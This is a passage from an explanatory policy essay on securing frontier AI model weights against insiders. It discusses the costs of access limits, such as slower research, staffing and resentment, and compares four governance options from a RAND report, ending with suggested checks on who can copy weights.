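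A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published themselves, and acknowledge that some might keep security measures secret for good reasons. Several of the companies also developed little of their own AI, so a promise about weights had little to do with their business. The scores are now two years old.

The study is better evidence that the commitments were hard to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, after about six months, what they did about each commitment. A company could reveal that it has an insider programme and how many people can copy its weights, without explaining how its alarms work.

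### What the limits cost

Strict access limits slow research because engineers have to wait for approvals and may have to rebuild tools that rely on reading the weights. RAND notes that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally needs full access to the weights and doesn't meet SL3. People who study a model's internal workings are often looking for safety problems, so careless limits could delay some safety research.

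The limits also require people and computing power. At SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. For a company with 5,000 employees, that is 250 people. OpenAI's new monitoring of its AI models adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That monitoring isn't mainly meant to catch dishonest staff, but its cost suggests how expensive close supervision can be.

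Staff may resist these limits, especially if they are used to open discussion and broad access. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' highest levels of protection for research ideas include limits on researchers' travel and communication. A scientist who dislikes such rules can move to a competitor with looser ones. Explaining the limits, and applying them to executives too, would probably reduce resentment, but the limits would still cause delays.

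Restricting access also means fewer people can see what a company does with its most powerful models, so fewer can notice and report misuse by its leaders. Logs that an outside reviewer can read would help, because a small group of executives couldn't then quietly approve one another's requests.

### What governments could require

A company that pays for strong security on its own may fall behind one that doesn't. It also bears only part of the damage if its weights get out, because strangers may suffer too. Competition may therefore produce too little security. But expensive rules could keep small firms out of the market and slow useful work.

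Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four options for AI:

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
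| Approval for companies that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

Government-enforced standards would need a new law. Inspectors could visit companies, government testers could try to break in, and a company that failed could face penalties or have to suspend operations. The proposal would also protect whistleblowers, so an engineer who knew that a rule on approvals wasn't being followed could tell somebody with the power to act.

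The second option would make good security a condition of government contracts. Companies that didn't want the contracts could ignore the requirements, and more might do so if the requirements were very strict. Under industry certification, companies would help write the rules, which might make the rules more practical and the companies more willing to follow them. But the companies could also keep the requirements weak to encourage others to join.

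Voluntary cooperation would be the easiest measure to start. The government could share intelligence about threats and give companies access to its security testers and staff vetting programmes. These would be useful additions, though vetting would do less than access limits to stop an employee whose views changed after the check.

Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI is likely to become and whether market incentives are enough to manage that danger. If policymakers think catastrophes are possible, strict government standards may be justified. If they expect less serious harm, a lighter approach may be enough. The ratings in the comparison are judgements. Even a legally binding system can fail if inspectors check paperwork without testing the defences.

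For reducing insider risk, a few requirements would matter more than the choice among the four options. A regulator or certifier could ask how many people can copy the weights, whether any of them can do it alone, and when an outside team last tested whether those answers were correct. A company could give this information to an inspector confidentially. These requirements would not restrict a developer that chooses to publish its weights, because it would have no secret copy to protect.
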